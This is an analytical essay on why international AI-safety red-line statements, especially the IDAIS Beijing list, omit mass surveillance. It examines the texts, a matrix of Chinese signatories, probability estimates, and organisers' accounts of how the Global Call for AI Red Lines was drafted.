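The Chinese version, The Elders' *各国政府必须立即采取行动，为公共利益管理人工智能* (2026), is no weaker on surveillance than the English. It uses the ordinary Chinese term for mass surveillance, 大规模监控, under the heading of the rule of law and human rights. The verb, 助长, is if anything harsher than "enabling", since Chinese writers mostly use it for encouraging something bad. The Chinese wording matters because Zeng Yi, a Beijing-based scientist, also signed, and his name appears on this version.

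The Elders' declaration, dated 27 March 2026, also states that AI safety "must be broadened to include its social, political, and economic impact". Three weeks later, according to Tsinghua University, Bengio and Russell, who had both signed the declaration, signed a statement in London about cyberattacks and biological misuse. They evidently see no contradiction in supporting a wide definition of AI safety in one place and working on a narrow part of it in another, perhaps because they take each forum's subject as given. Another possible explanation is that they knew their Chinese colleagues in London would object to anything wider, but that would leave Zeng's signature on the wider declaration unexplained.

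An earlier declaration co-sponsored by Bengio supports the same conclusion. Its signatories, who included officials from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote that AI systems must be in line with principles "safeguarding human rights, privacy, fairness, and dignity for all" (quoted in GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a global public good*). These principles are very general, and the Chinese government also uses the vocabulary of human rights, so a signature is little evidence of how the signatory would respond to a ban on camera networks. But it does make it unlikely that the words "rights" and "privacy" alone would have kept people in Chinese institutions from signing a statement.

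### Texts on catastrophic risk from outside IDAIS

If the mandate explanation is right, other people's texts on catastrophic risk should also omit surveillance. The best-known text, the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk, is a poor test. It is one sentence long and lists no prohibitions, so it had no room for surveillance or most of the Beijing items.

The promises AI companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024 are only a little more useful. Twenty technology organisations signed them, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*. The central pledge is to "set out thresholds at which severe risks" from a model would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. Each company chooses its own thresholds, and the pledge does not mention surveillance or any other specific danger.

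The companies' safety frameworks show more clearly why surveillance fits badly into red-line statements. The Global Call for AI Red Lines cites the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples of behaviour red lines already in use. Under these frameworks, the company measures whether a model has reached a dangerous level of some ability, and adds safeguards or stops if it has. OpenAI, for example, commits to halting development of a model with critical cyberattack abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards.

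This works for abilities that are dangerous in almost anyone's hands, but not well for surveillance, which relies on ordinary abilities such as recognising faces, transcribing speech and summarising messages. A model with these abilities is useful to both a hospital and a secret police force, and testing the model alone won't show which of them will use it. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War is consistent with this. The company, which had no Chinese co-signatories to consider, put its restriction on mass domestic surveillance in a customer contract, the usual place for a rule about use.

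Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence and Sherman's research bill are better texts to compare with the red-line statements than the Seoul pledge is, because they describe specific dangers. Both leave out surveillance.

Some of the Beijing vocabulary has also spread to American politics. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published with a March 2026 poll of likely US voters, includes a rule against "reckless architectures" that forbids designs that let AI systems self-replicate, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. People who fear losing control of AI seem to list much the same few items whoever they work with, though by 2026 they could also have been copying one another.

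The paper by Zeng, Guan and colleagues is the exception because it includes a line on mass surveillance. However, it was partly a response to the Beijing list, so it isn't independent evidence of what such lists contain.

### The documents side by side

The table classifies each text by how it treats surveillance. "Scope" separates texts about catastrophic or severe risks from those about AI's harms in general, and "form" shows whether a text contains behaviour red lines, use red lines or both.

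| Document | Scope | Form | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, Oxford (2023) | Catastrophic | Behaviour, but no list | Absent |
| IDAIS, Beijing (2024) | Catastrophic | Behaviour | Absent |
| IDAIS, Venice (2024) | Catastrophic | Behaviour, citing the Beijing list | Absent; privacy only in verification |
| IDAIS, Shanghai (2025) | Catastrophic | Behaviour | Absent from both published summaries |
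| IDAIS, London (2026) | Catastrophic | No red lines | Absent; privacy only in misuse monitoring |
| Center for AI Safety statement (2023) | Catastrophic | No prohibitions | Absent |
| Seoul company commitments (2024) | Severe risks | Company thresholds | Absent from the central pledge |
| Sanders and Casar's bill (2026) | Catastrophic | Behaviour | Absent from the definition of banned systems |
| Sherman's bill | Catastrophic | Behaviour | Absent from the list of targets |
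| Zeng and colleagues' paper | Catastrophic | Behaviour | Banned, with exceptions |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, operative text (2025) | General | No list | Absent; human rights violations named as a risk |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, FAQ (2025–26) | General | Both | Illustrative example, as a use |
| *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* | General | Both | Illustrative example, in both forms |
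| World Economic Forum (2025) | General | Behaviour | Illustrative example |
| The Elders (2026) | General | No prohibitions | Named as a risk |
| UNESCO recommendation (2021) | General | Use | Banned in the operative text |

A text's scope is a good predictor of whether it includes surveillance. Only one of the ten texts limited to catastrophic or severe risks includes it, while five of the six general texts do, and the sixth mentions human rights violations. Chinese participation is a weaker predictor. Zeng's paper, the Elders' declaration and the UNESCO recommendation all have Chinese names on them or the Chinese government's backing, and all include mass surveillance, while the two American bills don't include it. This supports the mandate explanation, although five of the ten narrow texts come from one series involving many of the same people, so they are closer to one observation than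 to five.

The table also allows a rough replacement for the guess of 0.95. Of the three catastrophic-risk texts from outside IDAIS that describe specific dangers, two omit surveillance. With such a small sample it would be rash to use two thirds as it stands. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary case of each kind:

(2 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.6

If a drafter with a catastrophic-risk mandate would omit surveillance with probability 0.6, the likelihood ratio in favour of bargaining is 1.0 / 0.6, or about 1.7. A reader who started at 50% for bargaining would move to about 63%, and one who started at 25% would move to about 36%. The missing line is stronger evidence than it was with the guess, but still far weaker than testimony would be. The probability drops to 0.6 because of a single paper, and, oddly, its lead author is one of the Chinese scientists who, on the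 usual account, would have refused to sign a statement that included surveillance.

The table can't separate mandate from anticipated refusal, because the founders may have chosen their subject with Chinese participants in mind.

The best support for the form explanation is the Global Call's FAQ, where the same organisers listed red lines for both AI uses and AI behaviours. They included surveillance under uses but not under behaviours. Three of the four behaviours they listed (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and self-replication) match items in the Beijing statement, which also leaves out surveillance. The organisers had read the Beijing statement and borrowed from it, which makes the match less striking.

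Form still can't be the whole explanation, because three of the texts in the table contain a surveillance rule for AI systems. Of the three, only the one by Zeng and his colleagues starts from the risk of catastrophe.

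## Who signed what

Some Chinese scientists have put their names to texts that mention surveillance, not only to narrow statements about runaway AI. Yao, Zhang and Xue co-wrote a paper that lists "pervasive surveillance" among the dangers of AI, and Zeng signed the Elders' declaration, which describes mass surveillance as a present harm. Neither text contains a ban, though, and a warning about surveillance is much easier to sign than a prohibition that would apply to one's own government.

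### The signature matrix

The table covers eight documents: the five IDAIS statements, the Global Call, the Elders' declaration and the paper, which appeared in *Science* in May 2024. It includes everyone working in mainland China whose name is on at least two of them. A tick means the name is on the published list, a dash means it isn't, and a question mark means the record is incomplete or contradictory.

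| Name and main affiliation | Oxford 2023 | Beijing 2024 | *Science* 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 | Global Call 2025 | Elders 2026 | London 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao, Tsinghua | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| Ya-Qin Zhang, Tsinghua | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ? | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ |
| Xue Lan, Tsinghua | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ? |
| Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | ? |
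| Zhang HongJiang, Beijing Academy of AI | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | – | – | ? |
| Fu Ying, former vice foreign minister | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | ? |
| Huang Tiejun, Beijing Academy of AI | – | ✓ | – | – | – | ✓ | – | ? |
| Tang Jie, Z.ai and Tsinghua | – | – | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | ? |
| Brian Tse, Concordia AI | – | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | ? |
| Gao Qiqi, Fudan University | – | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | – | ? |
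| Wang Zhongyuan, Beijing Academy of AI | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | – | – | ? |
| Yang Yaodong, Peking University | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | – | – | ? |
| Tian Tian, RealAI | – | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | – | – | ? |
| He Tianxing, Tsinghua | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | ? |
| Lu Chaochao, Shanghai AI Laboratory | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | ? |

The names for the first four dialogues come from the lists IDAIS published under each statement. For London, Tsinghua University names Yao and Zhang and says only that many other researchers signed, so the rest of that column is unknown.

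It is unclear whether Zhang signed the Venice statement. He attended, according to Tsinghua University's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), but his name is missing from the list under the statement, and the organisers' records conflict. They also conflict on whether Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, signed, so a clerical error is more likely than a Chinese objection.

A dash doesn't mean that someone refused to sign. Only some of the 20 or so participants at Oxford signed the statement, as Tsinghua University noted in a Chinese-language account. Zhou Bowen, whose laboratory co-hosted the Shanghai meeting, took part but isn't among the signatories. The Elders' declaration has just 16 signatories, so almost no one of any nationality is on it.

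Zeng's absence from the Shanghai list may matter more, because he is the only scientist in the table known to have published a proposal for a red line on mass surveillance. If he wasn't at the July 2025 meeting, perhaps nobody there had much interest in adding one.

Another 16 people in mainland China signed one document each. Most, including ByteDance's head of research and a co-founder of the AI company Stepfun, were at the Beijing or Shanghai dialogues. Six of them signed the Global Call.

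Thirteen people working in mainland China have signed the Global Call, according to its website and the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories*. Seven are in the table. The other six are Xianyuan Zhan and Liang Zheng, both academics at Tsinghua; Qi Jiayin, a professor at Guangzhou University; a teacher in Guizhou; the founder of a Beijing law firm; and a manager at a company in Tianjin.

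Four Chinese organisations also signed: the Beijing Academy of AI, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (which Zeng heads), the AI developer Z.ai and the Shanghai AI Research Institute. The Beijing Academy of AI co-hosted the March 2024 meeting and was well placed to veto a line on surveillance there, yet it later joined a campaign whose organisers give a ban on mass surveillance as an example of a red line.

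### Who stayed away from the Global Call

IDAIS lists 24 signatories of the Beijing statement, of whom 13 worked in mainland China. Five of those 13 (38%) later signed the Global Call as individuals: Yao, Zhang, Xue, Zeng and Huang. Eight of the other 11 (73%) also did.

The gap could mean that something in the Global Call put Chinese scientists off, but the numbers are so small that it could also be chance. If nationality had no effect on who signed, the probability of a gap at least this large would be about 0.12 by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples.

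Three of the eight Chinese scientists who didn't sign lead organisations that did. Zhang HongJiang and Wang Zhongyuan held senior posts at the Beijing Academy of AI, and Zhang Peng runs Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI. Of the other five, three came from business, Yang Yaodong is an academic, and Fu Ying is a former diplomat. The organisers haven't published a list of the people they asked, so any of the eight may never have been invited.

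The Global Call for AI Red Lines was also sensitive for someone in Beijing for reasons other than surveillance. Its launch press release named Yao one line above Audrey Tang, whom it described as "Taiwan's first Digital Minister". Taiwan AI Labs signed too, as did the director general of Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group that has long criticised China. A cautious Chinese scientist could have found any of this harder to explain than an example in a FAQ. But Yao, Zhang, Xue and Zeng were all still listed on the website in mid-2026.

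### The *Science* paper

Ten weeks after the Beijing meeting, *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), a short consensus paper by 25 researchers. Four of them worked in China: Yao, Zhang, Xue and Gao Qiqi, who was then at a university of political science and law in Shanghai. The paper warns that AI could "facilitate automated warfare, customized mass manipulation, and pervasive surveillance", especially in the hands of a few powerful actors.

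This is stronger evidence than anything in the Global Call's FAQ, because the words are in the paper itself. Co-authors take responsibility for what a scientific paper contains, though in practice few people on a 25-author paper argue over every clause. The paper is about extreme risks, as the Beijing statement is, and three of its four Chinese authors had signed that statement. So neither the subject nor the people they were working with kept them from putting their names to a text that mentions surveillance.

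But Bengio and colleagues mention a risk without drawing a red line, and they name no state. "A few powerful actors" could equally mean governments or large technology companies, and a reader in Beijing might well think of American companies.

The paper also omits surveillance when it proposes remedies. Bengio and colleagues want governments to require developers to give outside auditors deep access to their models, to check for dangerous capabilities such as self-replication, large-scale persuasion, breaking into computer systems, developing weapons (including autonomous ones) and making pandemic pathogens widely accessible. Of the three dangers in the earlier sentence, manipulation reappears in this list as persuasion and automated warfare as autonomous weapons, but surveillance has no counterpart.

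As with the companies' safety frameworks, auditors look for unusual abilities, and surveillance needs none. That explains the lack of a rule on surveillance at least as well as tact towards the Chinese co-authors does. The paper therefore suggests that drafters can have surveillance in mind without writing a rule about it for AI systems.

Bengio and colleagues ask regulators to monitor model development and supercomputer use, much as the Beijing signatories wanted governments to have "visibility" into advanced AI.

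### What signing the Global Call committed anyone to

The Global Call does not show that Yao, Zhang, Xue and Zeng support a ban on mass surveillance, given the disclaimers in its FAQ. The organisers leave the definition of any red line to later talks between scientists and diplomats.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines included the disclaimer that it endorses no specific red line in a launch post, which also reproduced much of the FAQ, including the surveillance example. According to the post, Arthur Grimonpont drafted the FAQ and three other people revised it substantially. None of the four is among the Chinese signatories. If the organisers regarded the FAQ as something that hundreds of people had signed, their later edits to the examples would be improper.

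It is unclear whether the signatories, including the four scientists, saw the FAQ before they signed. In the launch post, the organisers thank the people who wrote the FAQ but don't mention showing it to anyone. More than 200 prominent people had signed by the launch, so their invitations must have gone out earlier, and these could have included the full FAQ, a draft or only the text of the Call.

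People who signed later had a better chance of seeing the surveillance example in the FAQ, because the FAQ is on the same web page as the signing form. Qi Jiayin probably signed later, since the organisers list her separately from the initial signatories. Z.ai and the Shanghai AI Research Institute probably did too. The list of organisations runs in roughly alphabetical order, then starts again with what look like later additions, which include both. None of this shows that anyone read the example.

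How much a signature reveals about someone's attitude to a ban depends on two unknowns. Let *r* be the probability that a signatory had read the surveillance example. Let *d* be the probability that reading it would put off someone who would refuse to sign an outright ban. A scientist who would accept a ban signs the Call with some probability *p*. One who would refuse a ban signs with the same probability, unless he has read the example and it has put him off, so his probability is *p* × (1 − *r* × *d*). The likelihood ratio in favour of "would accept a ban" is then:

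1 / (1 − *r* × *d*)

If nobody read the FAQ, *r* is 0 and the ratio is 1, so the signature is no evidence. Suppose half the signatories read it (*r* = 0.5) and the example would deter 30% of those who would refuse a ban (*d* = 0.3). The ratio is then 1 / 0.85, or about 1.18, and a reader who started at 50% would move to 54%. Even if every signatory had read it and the example would have deterred half the refusers, the ratio would be only 2, and the same reader would move to 67%. These numbers are invented, but *d* is probably low, because a reluctant signatory can see from the disclaimers that he isn't endorsing the example.

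The Chinese signatories stayed on the list, which is slight further evidence that they could tolerate the surveillance example. They may not have known in September 2025 what the organisers were saying, but they or their offices have since had many months to find out. A scientist who found the example intolerable could have asked to be removed. However, a public withdrawal would have been embarrassing and would have drawn far more attention to the subject than a line in a FAQ.

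### Cover from UNESCO and from state television

The example's source would also have made it easier for a Chinese signatory to accept. The Global Call for AI Red Lines credits the example to the UNESCO recommendation, which China's government had adopted. If an official in Beijing had asked Xue or Yao why his name was linked to a ban on mass surveillance, he could have replied that the government had accepted the same principle in 2021.

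The signatures are less impressive because China had already adopted a similar principle in UNESCO's recommendation. A scientist who signs a statement close to a principle his government has adopted takes little risk, and shows little about whether he would support a ban his government opposed. UNESCO's text is also only a recommendation, so China could adopt it without taking on an enforceable duty.

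But the precedent also weakens the usual explanation for the Beijing statement. The UNESCO recommendation was more than two years old when the scientists met in March 2024, so acceptable wording on surveillance already existed, even if the subject was impossible to raise for other reasons. A participant could have proposed the UNESCO principle, and a Chinese colleague or host would have found it awkward to object to something their own government had approved.

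However, the cover works only for general wording. Governments tend to use the label "mass surveillance" for what other governments do, and officials can describe a national camera network as crime prevention. A scientist could therefore endorse the UNESCO principle without admitting that it applied to China. He could not do the same with a ban that mentioned live face recognition in public squares. The precedent therefore makes it more likely that Chinese scientists would have accepted a vague line, but it is almost no evidence about whether they would have accepted a precise one.

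CGTN, the international arm of China's state broadcaster, also published a story about the launch from the French news agency AFP, *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN*. The story includes a list of further possible red lines, attributed to the people behind the campaign, that begins with "mass surveillance, social scoring".

CGTN's editors evidently considered the phrase printable, but CGTN publishes in English for foreigners, so its choices are a poor guide to what a newspaper could print for readers in China. The story also doesn't link China to surveillance or mention any Chinese signatory. It lists abstract dangers and names four American AI developers, so an editor would probably have found little to object to.

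The story is more useful as evidence of timing. AFP's reporters already had the surveillance example when the campaign launched at the UN, which confirms that the organisers didn't add it after securing the Chinese signatures.

### The missing case

I found no statement that bans mass surveillance by states in its operative text and is signed by a scientist working in mainland China. I also found no documented refusal to sign one. Either would come close to settling whether scientists there would sign such a ban.

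The Elders' declaration comes closest to a signed ban, because Zeng and the other signatories ask governments to act urgently on problems including mass surveillance. That goes further than the *Science* paper, which says that AI could enable surveillance.

Someone in his position could still sign the declaration comfortably. The Elders and their co-signatories write that people expect governments to regulate companies so that profit doesn't come before public safety. They mostly present companies as the problem and governments as the solution, except in the passage on weapons, where they accuse armed forces of adopting commercial AI too early. The sentence on surveillance has "AI systems" as its subject and doesn't identify who conducts the surveillance.

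The paper by Zeng, Guan and colleagues comes closer in one respect, because it proposes a prohibition. But Zeng co-wrote it and could shape the wording, which is different from accepting a line someone else proposed. The prohibition also allows exceptions with "societal approval", so it isn't a red line by the Global Call's definition.

The Chinese government has come closer to the missing case than any Chinese scientist in the matrix. It adopted the UNESCO recommendation, which has the surveillance ban in its operative text. Diplomats can do this more easily than scientists because they know that a recommendation isn't binding, and no one will ask them whether they had permission.

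A refusal would be much harder to find than a signature, so the lack of one on record is weak evidence that nobody refused. The Global Call's staff review each submission and publish the names of people who sign, but not of those who decline, and a professor who objects to a sentence can leave the email unanswered. The IDAIS lists also record only acceptances. Fu Ying's absence from the Global Call's list therefore doesn't show whether she turned it down because of the surveillance example.

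A scientist's absence from the Global Call's list isn't reliable evidence of Chinese reluctance. Gao Qiqi isn't on the list, but he had already co-written the *Science* paper, which refers to pervasive surveillance, and signed the Shanghai statement, which calls for global red lines. The FAQ is therefore an unlikely reason for his absence.

An organiser could still test this by sending the 13 Chinese signatories of the Beijing list a new statement containing only UNESCO's principle on mass surveillance, and a second version adding that the rule applies to police and security agencies. How many would sign the first but not the second is now guesswork, although few organisers would risk their Chinese contacts to find out.

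### The same few people

The ticks in the matrix are not all independent observations, because many come from the same people or institutions. The eight documents have 63 confirmed signatures from 31 people in mainland China, including those who appear only once. Yao, Zhang, Xue and Zeng account for 23 of these signatures. Eight of the 31 people have posts at Tsinghua, and another three have led the Beijing Academy of AI.

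Only five of the 31 have put their names to any of the texts, among the eight, that mention surveillance in their own wording. Four did so by co-writing the *Science* paper, and Zeng did so through the Elders. It is more accurate to attribute their agreement to a few very senior people, three of them at one university, than to "Chinese scientists".

The same group appears in other documents. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that warns of human extinction from AI, collected Chinese statements on the dangers of AI in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Apart from officials and official documents, the report relies on four people: Yao, Xue, Zeng and Xiao Qian, a Tsinghua scholar. It cites Zeng's briefing to the UN Security Council and his signatures on the 2023 letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments and the Center for AI Safety's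 statement on extinction risk. In April 2026, Zeng and Xue appeared on a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders.

The overlap isn't limited to Western campaigns. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* comes from a Chinese-led organisation, and its contributors include Zeng and a member of the Beijing Academy of AI. They also include Hu Naying, who signed the Shanghai statement. So did Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who is on the list as well and who also signed the Global Call. (The list mixes authors with people who only sent comments, so it isn't a list of endorsements.)

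Three filters produce this pattern. Organisers invite people they already know, who speak English and whose names will impress a minister. Those people need enough standing at home to sign a foreign document without getting into trouble, and they have to care about the subject. A young researcher at a provincial university who worries about surveillance would not be invited and would lack the standing to sign, while a senior engineer at a camera company would probably not care about the subject. Neither appears in the matrix, though the views of both are part of what Chinese scientists think.

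This could bias the evidence in either direction. The regular signatories may be bolder than their colleagues, because they are unusually worried about AI and their reputations protect them. They may also be more careful, because they have access to officials and would lose it. In either case, their signatures shouldn't count as separate evidence. With the earlier likelihood ratio of 1.18, four independent signatures on the Global Call would give a combined ratio of 1.18 to the fourth power, or about 1.9. But Yao, Zhang and Xue work at the same university, and all four scientists had worked together at IDAIS. If one of them checked whether signing was safe and told the others, the combined ratio would stay close to 1.18.

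Selection matters less for a narrower version of the question, because the organisers of the Beijing meeting needed the particular 13 who signed, not a representative sample of Chinese scientists. Four of those 13 have since signed texts that describe surveillance as a danger, and a fifth, Huang Tiejun, has signed the Global Call. The other eight have no comparable record in these documents. They include Fu Ying, the best-connected diplomat on the list, and all four of its business figures. If only these eight had refused to sign over a line on surveillance, the Beijing statement would still have had China's only Turing Award winner, but nobody from the Chinese companies that build AI.

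## What organisers and critics have said about the drafting

No organiser or participant is known to have said publicly that the drafters in Beijing dropped surveillance to win Chinese signatures. The organisers of the Global Call have been more open about their own drafting, and one of them has described leaving out the word "extinction" so that heads of state and organisations would sign.

### The word "extinction"

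Charbel-Raphaël Segerie heads the French Center for AI Safety and was one of the Global Call's two lead organisers. After the launch, a reader complained online that the text didn't mention the risk of human extinction. Segerie replied that the team had "hesitated a lot" over the word. He wrote that they had deliberately not centred the message on it because it "would have prevented most of the heads of state and organizations from signing", and that they wanted the broadest and most influential coalition they could get.

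The text warns instead that people may lose meaningful control over AI. Segerie called this the precursor to most of the worst outcomes, including extinction. He said the team had tested ideas early on with signatories, who favoured loss of control as the more concrete concept for policymakers and the public.

This is the clearest admission by anyone behind these statements that organisers shaped a text to get signatures. Anyone who suspects the same of the Beijing statement can fairly cite it as evidence that people in this field think this way. It doesn't show much more than that, because the Global Call needed politicians and more than 200 other prominent names, while the Beijing organisers needed the agreement of about two dozen people who had come to discuss AI catastrophes.

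The Chinese scientists don't seem to have objected to mentioning extinction. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* (2024) quotes the Beijing statement's warning of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". Thirteen people working in mainland China signed that statement, and Zeng had also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. Segerie thought the subject would scare off heads of state, but it had been acceptable in Beijing 18 months earlier, so one group's sensitivities don't reliably predict another's.

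Segerie's team dropped the word "extinction" but kept the subject by referring to loss of control instead. Russell comes close to naming extinction in his comment on the campaign's website, where he urges world powers to make sure that highly capable AI is not the last event in human history. If the Beijing drafters had made a similar compromise over surveillance, one might expect their statement to include a milder substitute, such as a phrase about privacy or the abuse of power. The lack of one is slight evidence against a compromise, since people who give up a word in a negotiation usually get something in return.

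### Why the examples went into the FAQ

Segerie had a different reason for keeping specific red lines out of the Global Call. He wrote in *Charbel-Raphaël's Shortform*, a page of his short posts, that including even one would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project". The core team was too unsure of the wording, and he thought some versions would do more harm than good.

This reason applies to all eight original examples. The FAQ lists surveillance alongside nuclear launch decisions and self-replication, and China's government or its scientists had already endorsed red lines on those two. Its placement in the FAQ is therefore weak evidence of a concession to Chinese signatories. Surveillance may still have been one of the items that made a list look suicidal, because Segerie didn't say which red line would have lost which signature.

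Su Cizem, one of the people who revised the FAQ, gave a longer history in Into AI Safety's *Drawing Red Lines w/ Su Cizem*, a podcast interview. The campaign grew out of disappointment with the Paris AI summit of February 2025. The team first wrote a statement asking for the summits to return to safety, and had collected signatures from senior people when they began to wonder whether to ask for something bigger. It took them a couple of months to settle on red lines. (Some of Segerie's colleagues had expected to finish the whole project in ten days.)

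Cizem called red lines "the least common denominator", meaning items that hardly anyone objects to. She also compared talks between rival countries to a family dinner where Republicans and Democrats discuss one issue they all care about and avoid the rest. This is close to the method behind anticipated refusal. But her campaign still published a surveillance example, so her colleagues evidently didn't think it would disrupt such talks.

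She also gave a reason for keeping the list narrow that doesn't depend on anyone's objections. At the AI summit in India in February 2026, she co-led a session on where countries could usefully cooperate on red lines. She said some risks are more contained within a country and depend on how it thinks about certain human rights, while others cross borders by their nature. Her examples of cross-border risks were certain chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, certain cyber risks and some loss-of-control scenarios.

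Her cross-border examples largely overlap with the Beijing list. She didn't say where surveillance belongs, but a government's surveillance of its own streets seems like a domestic matter, at least until it exports the equipment. Scientists could leave surveillance off an international list for this reason without thinking about China. The reasoning would also suit the Chinese government, whose diplomats routinely answer human rights criticism by calling the subject an internal affair.

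### Habryka's objection

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Segerie was posting, thought the campaign had given up too much to win broad support. Their exchange began under Segerie's report on a UN Security Council debate about AI. Segerie was pleased that almost every member seemed to favour some red line. China's representative, for instance, had said that AI must remain under human control and had opposed autonomous weapons that operate without human intervention.

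Habryka wrote that he was glad about the project overall, but that none of the lines "seem very red to me". He argued that everyone would like a clear line and that the central question was where to put it. His example was the UN Secretary-General's demand that AI never lower the barriers to acquiring prohibited weapons. He argued that current systems already give at least some help with bioweapons, so by that standard the world has crossed the line. Segerie answered that the demand wasn't one of the campaign's own red lines and referred him to the FAQ.

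The FAQ didn't persuade Habryka, who thought its examples sounded like "generic targets for AI regulation". He used "red line" to mean an identifiable threshold that triggers a drastic response when crossed. He thought mass surveillance failed this test because governments and companies already use AI for it. He made up three bad red lines, including a ban on AI systems that take water from communities short of it, and said he couldn't clearly distinguish them from the campaign's. By the end he was much less confident that the project was good. He expected confusion and conflict once people found out they had signed off on "drastically different things".

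Segerie replied that the Call was the first step and finding the best red lines was the second. He argued that a threshold can be arbitrary and still work, such as a limit of one in 10,000 per year on the chance of a catastrophe at a nuclear plant or with an aircraft, where adding or removing a zero would not harm the principle. He said a technical body could set such limits for AI and update them as the science improved. He also offered sharper red lines. One would ban any system that an expert panel judged to have a non-trivial probability of killing everyone. Another, from OpenAI's safety framework, would apply when a model could produce a generation's worth of AI progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. He accepted that people could see the Call's broad wording as "vague or even evasive".

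Habryka is right about surveillance by his own definition of a red line, but not by the campaign's. The organisers define a red line as a prohibition, and governments can prohibit things that are already happening. The Mine Ban Treaty, which the organisers cite as a precedent, outlawed a weapon that armies had used for decades.

But a prohibition needs a definition too, and the FAQ doesn't define mass surveillance. Segerie's argument about arbitrary thresholds doesn't supply a definition either. Engineers can estimate the yearly chance of a reactor accident and regulators can then argue about the acceptable number, whereas a government that films a whole city does so on purpose, so there is no accident rate to cap. A usable definition would have to cover matters like whom the authorities may watch, on what grounds and how long they may keep the recordings. Segerie gave sharper examples for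 superintelligence, self-improvement and cyberattacks, but none for surveillance.

This further weakens the Chinese signatures as evidence. Even if Andrew Yao and the director general of Reporters Without Borders both read the surveillance example and approved of it, they could have had quite different practices in mind.

The comments that eight signatories wrote for the website of the Global Call for AI Red Lines offer a small test of whether people signed different things. Four of the eight, including Russell and Bengio, write about increasingly capable AI. Maria Ressa writes about "epistemic chaos", engineered pandemics and human rights violations. Zeng writes that red lines need "unity of knowing and acting" from both humans and AI. The other two are more general. None of the eight mentions surveillance. Their emphasis varies, but all of it fits the dangers described in the Call, so "drastically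 different" seems too strong for this group. (The organisers presumably chose which comments to display.)

Segerie also told Habryka that the FAQ "makes it pretty clear what people are signing on for". This seems to conflict with the campaign's disclaimer that it doesn't focus on endorsing any specific red line. Segerie's remark would mean that Yao, Zhang, Xue and Zeng signed up to a list that includes a ban on mass surveillance, while the disclaimer would mean that they signed a request for rules that others would write later. The disclaimer deserves more weight because the organisers published it for signatories to rely on, while Segerie was defending his project in an online argument.

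### Two days in Beijing

The IDAIS organisers have published nothing as frank as Segerie's comments, but their announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, gives the programme of the Beijing meeting. On the first day, the scientists presented their research agendas and discussed possible regulation, and the discussion "culminated in a consensus statement". On the second day, they met officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.ai, and discussed existential risk and, above all, the need for international cooperation.

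By this account, the officials saw the list only after the scientists had agreed on it. If they influenced its contents, they must have done so earlier, perhaps through the Beijing Academy of AI. The officials' reported enthusiasm is also hard to interpret, because the announcement doesn't name or quote any of them, and the list they welcomed didn't restrict the Chinese state's own use of cameras. It is unclear how they would have received a sixth item on surveillance.

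The timetable suggests that someone may have settled the scope before the meeting. About two dozen people would struggle to write five red lines and measures to enforce them in a day that also included research presentations, so they probably started from a draft. In their guide, Guest and colleagues allow organisers to bring proposals as long as participants can meaningfully shape the result. If the organisers brought a draft that left out surveillance, the main decision had already been made, and a participant could truthfully remember no discussion of the subject. That draft would then be better evidence of how the scope was decided than the minutes.

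The organisers were almost certainly aware of surveillance as an issue. Before he ran the Safe AI Forum, Heide studied Chinese AI policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Earlier, he had researched Chinese data and technology policy at the Mercator Institute for China Studies and two other organisations, according to his FAR.AI profile, *Fynn Heide*. A specialist in Chinese data policy would almost certainly think of camera networks, even if a computer scientist focused on superhuman AI might not. Heide's background doesn't show that he considered surveillance for the Beijing list, but it makes it less likely that everyone involved forgot about it.

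### What participants told the press

In their public remarks, the participants talked about what they had discussed but not what they had left out. After the Oxford meeting, the Center for Human-Compatible AI wrote that attendees had tried to build a shared understanding of the risks and lay the foundations for preventing "worst-case outcomes". Zhang called for heavy investment in safety research, and Yao for global cooperation. Bengio wanted developers to demonstrate that their approach was safe before training and deploying AI systems. Russell added that if they couldn't, "they cannot build or deploy their systems."

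The Ditchley Foundation, which describes its purpose as the renewal of democratic societies, was one of the partners in Oxford. It might well have cared about state surveillance, but the subject doesn't appear in the Oxford statement either.

After the Beijing meeting, Bengio again spoke about future systems. DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development 'red lines'* quotes him as saying that "science doesn't know how to make sure" that artificial general intelligence is safe. As quoted by Silicon UK, Toby Ord spoke of "remarkable agreement" only "when it comes to AI safety", including the red lines humanity must never cross. He was describing agreement on the questions the meeting took up, so his comment does not show how the organisers chose them.

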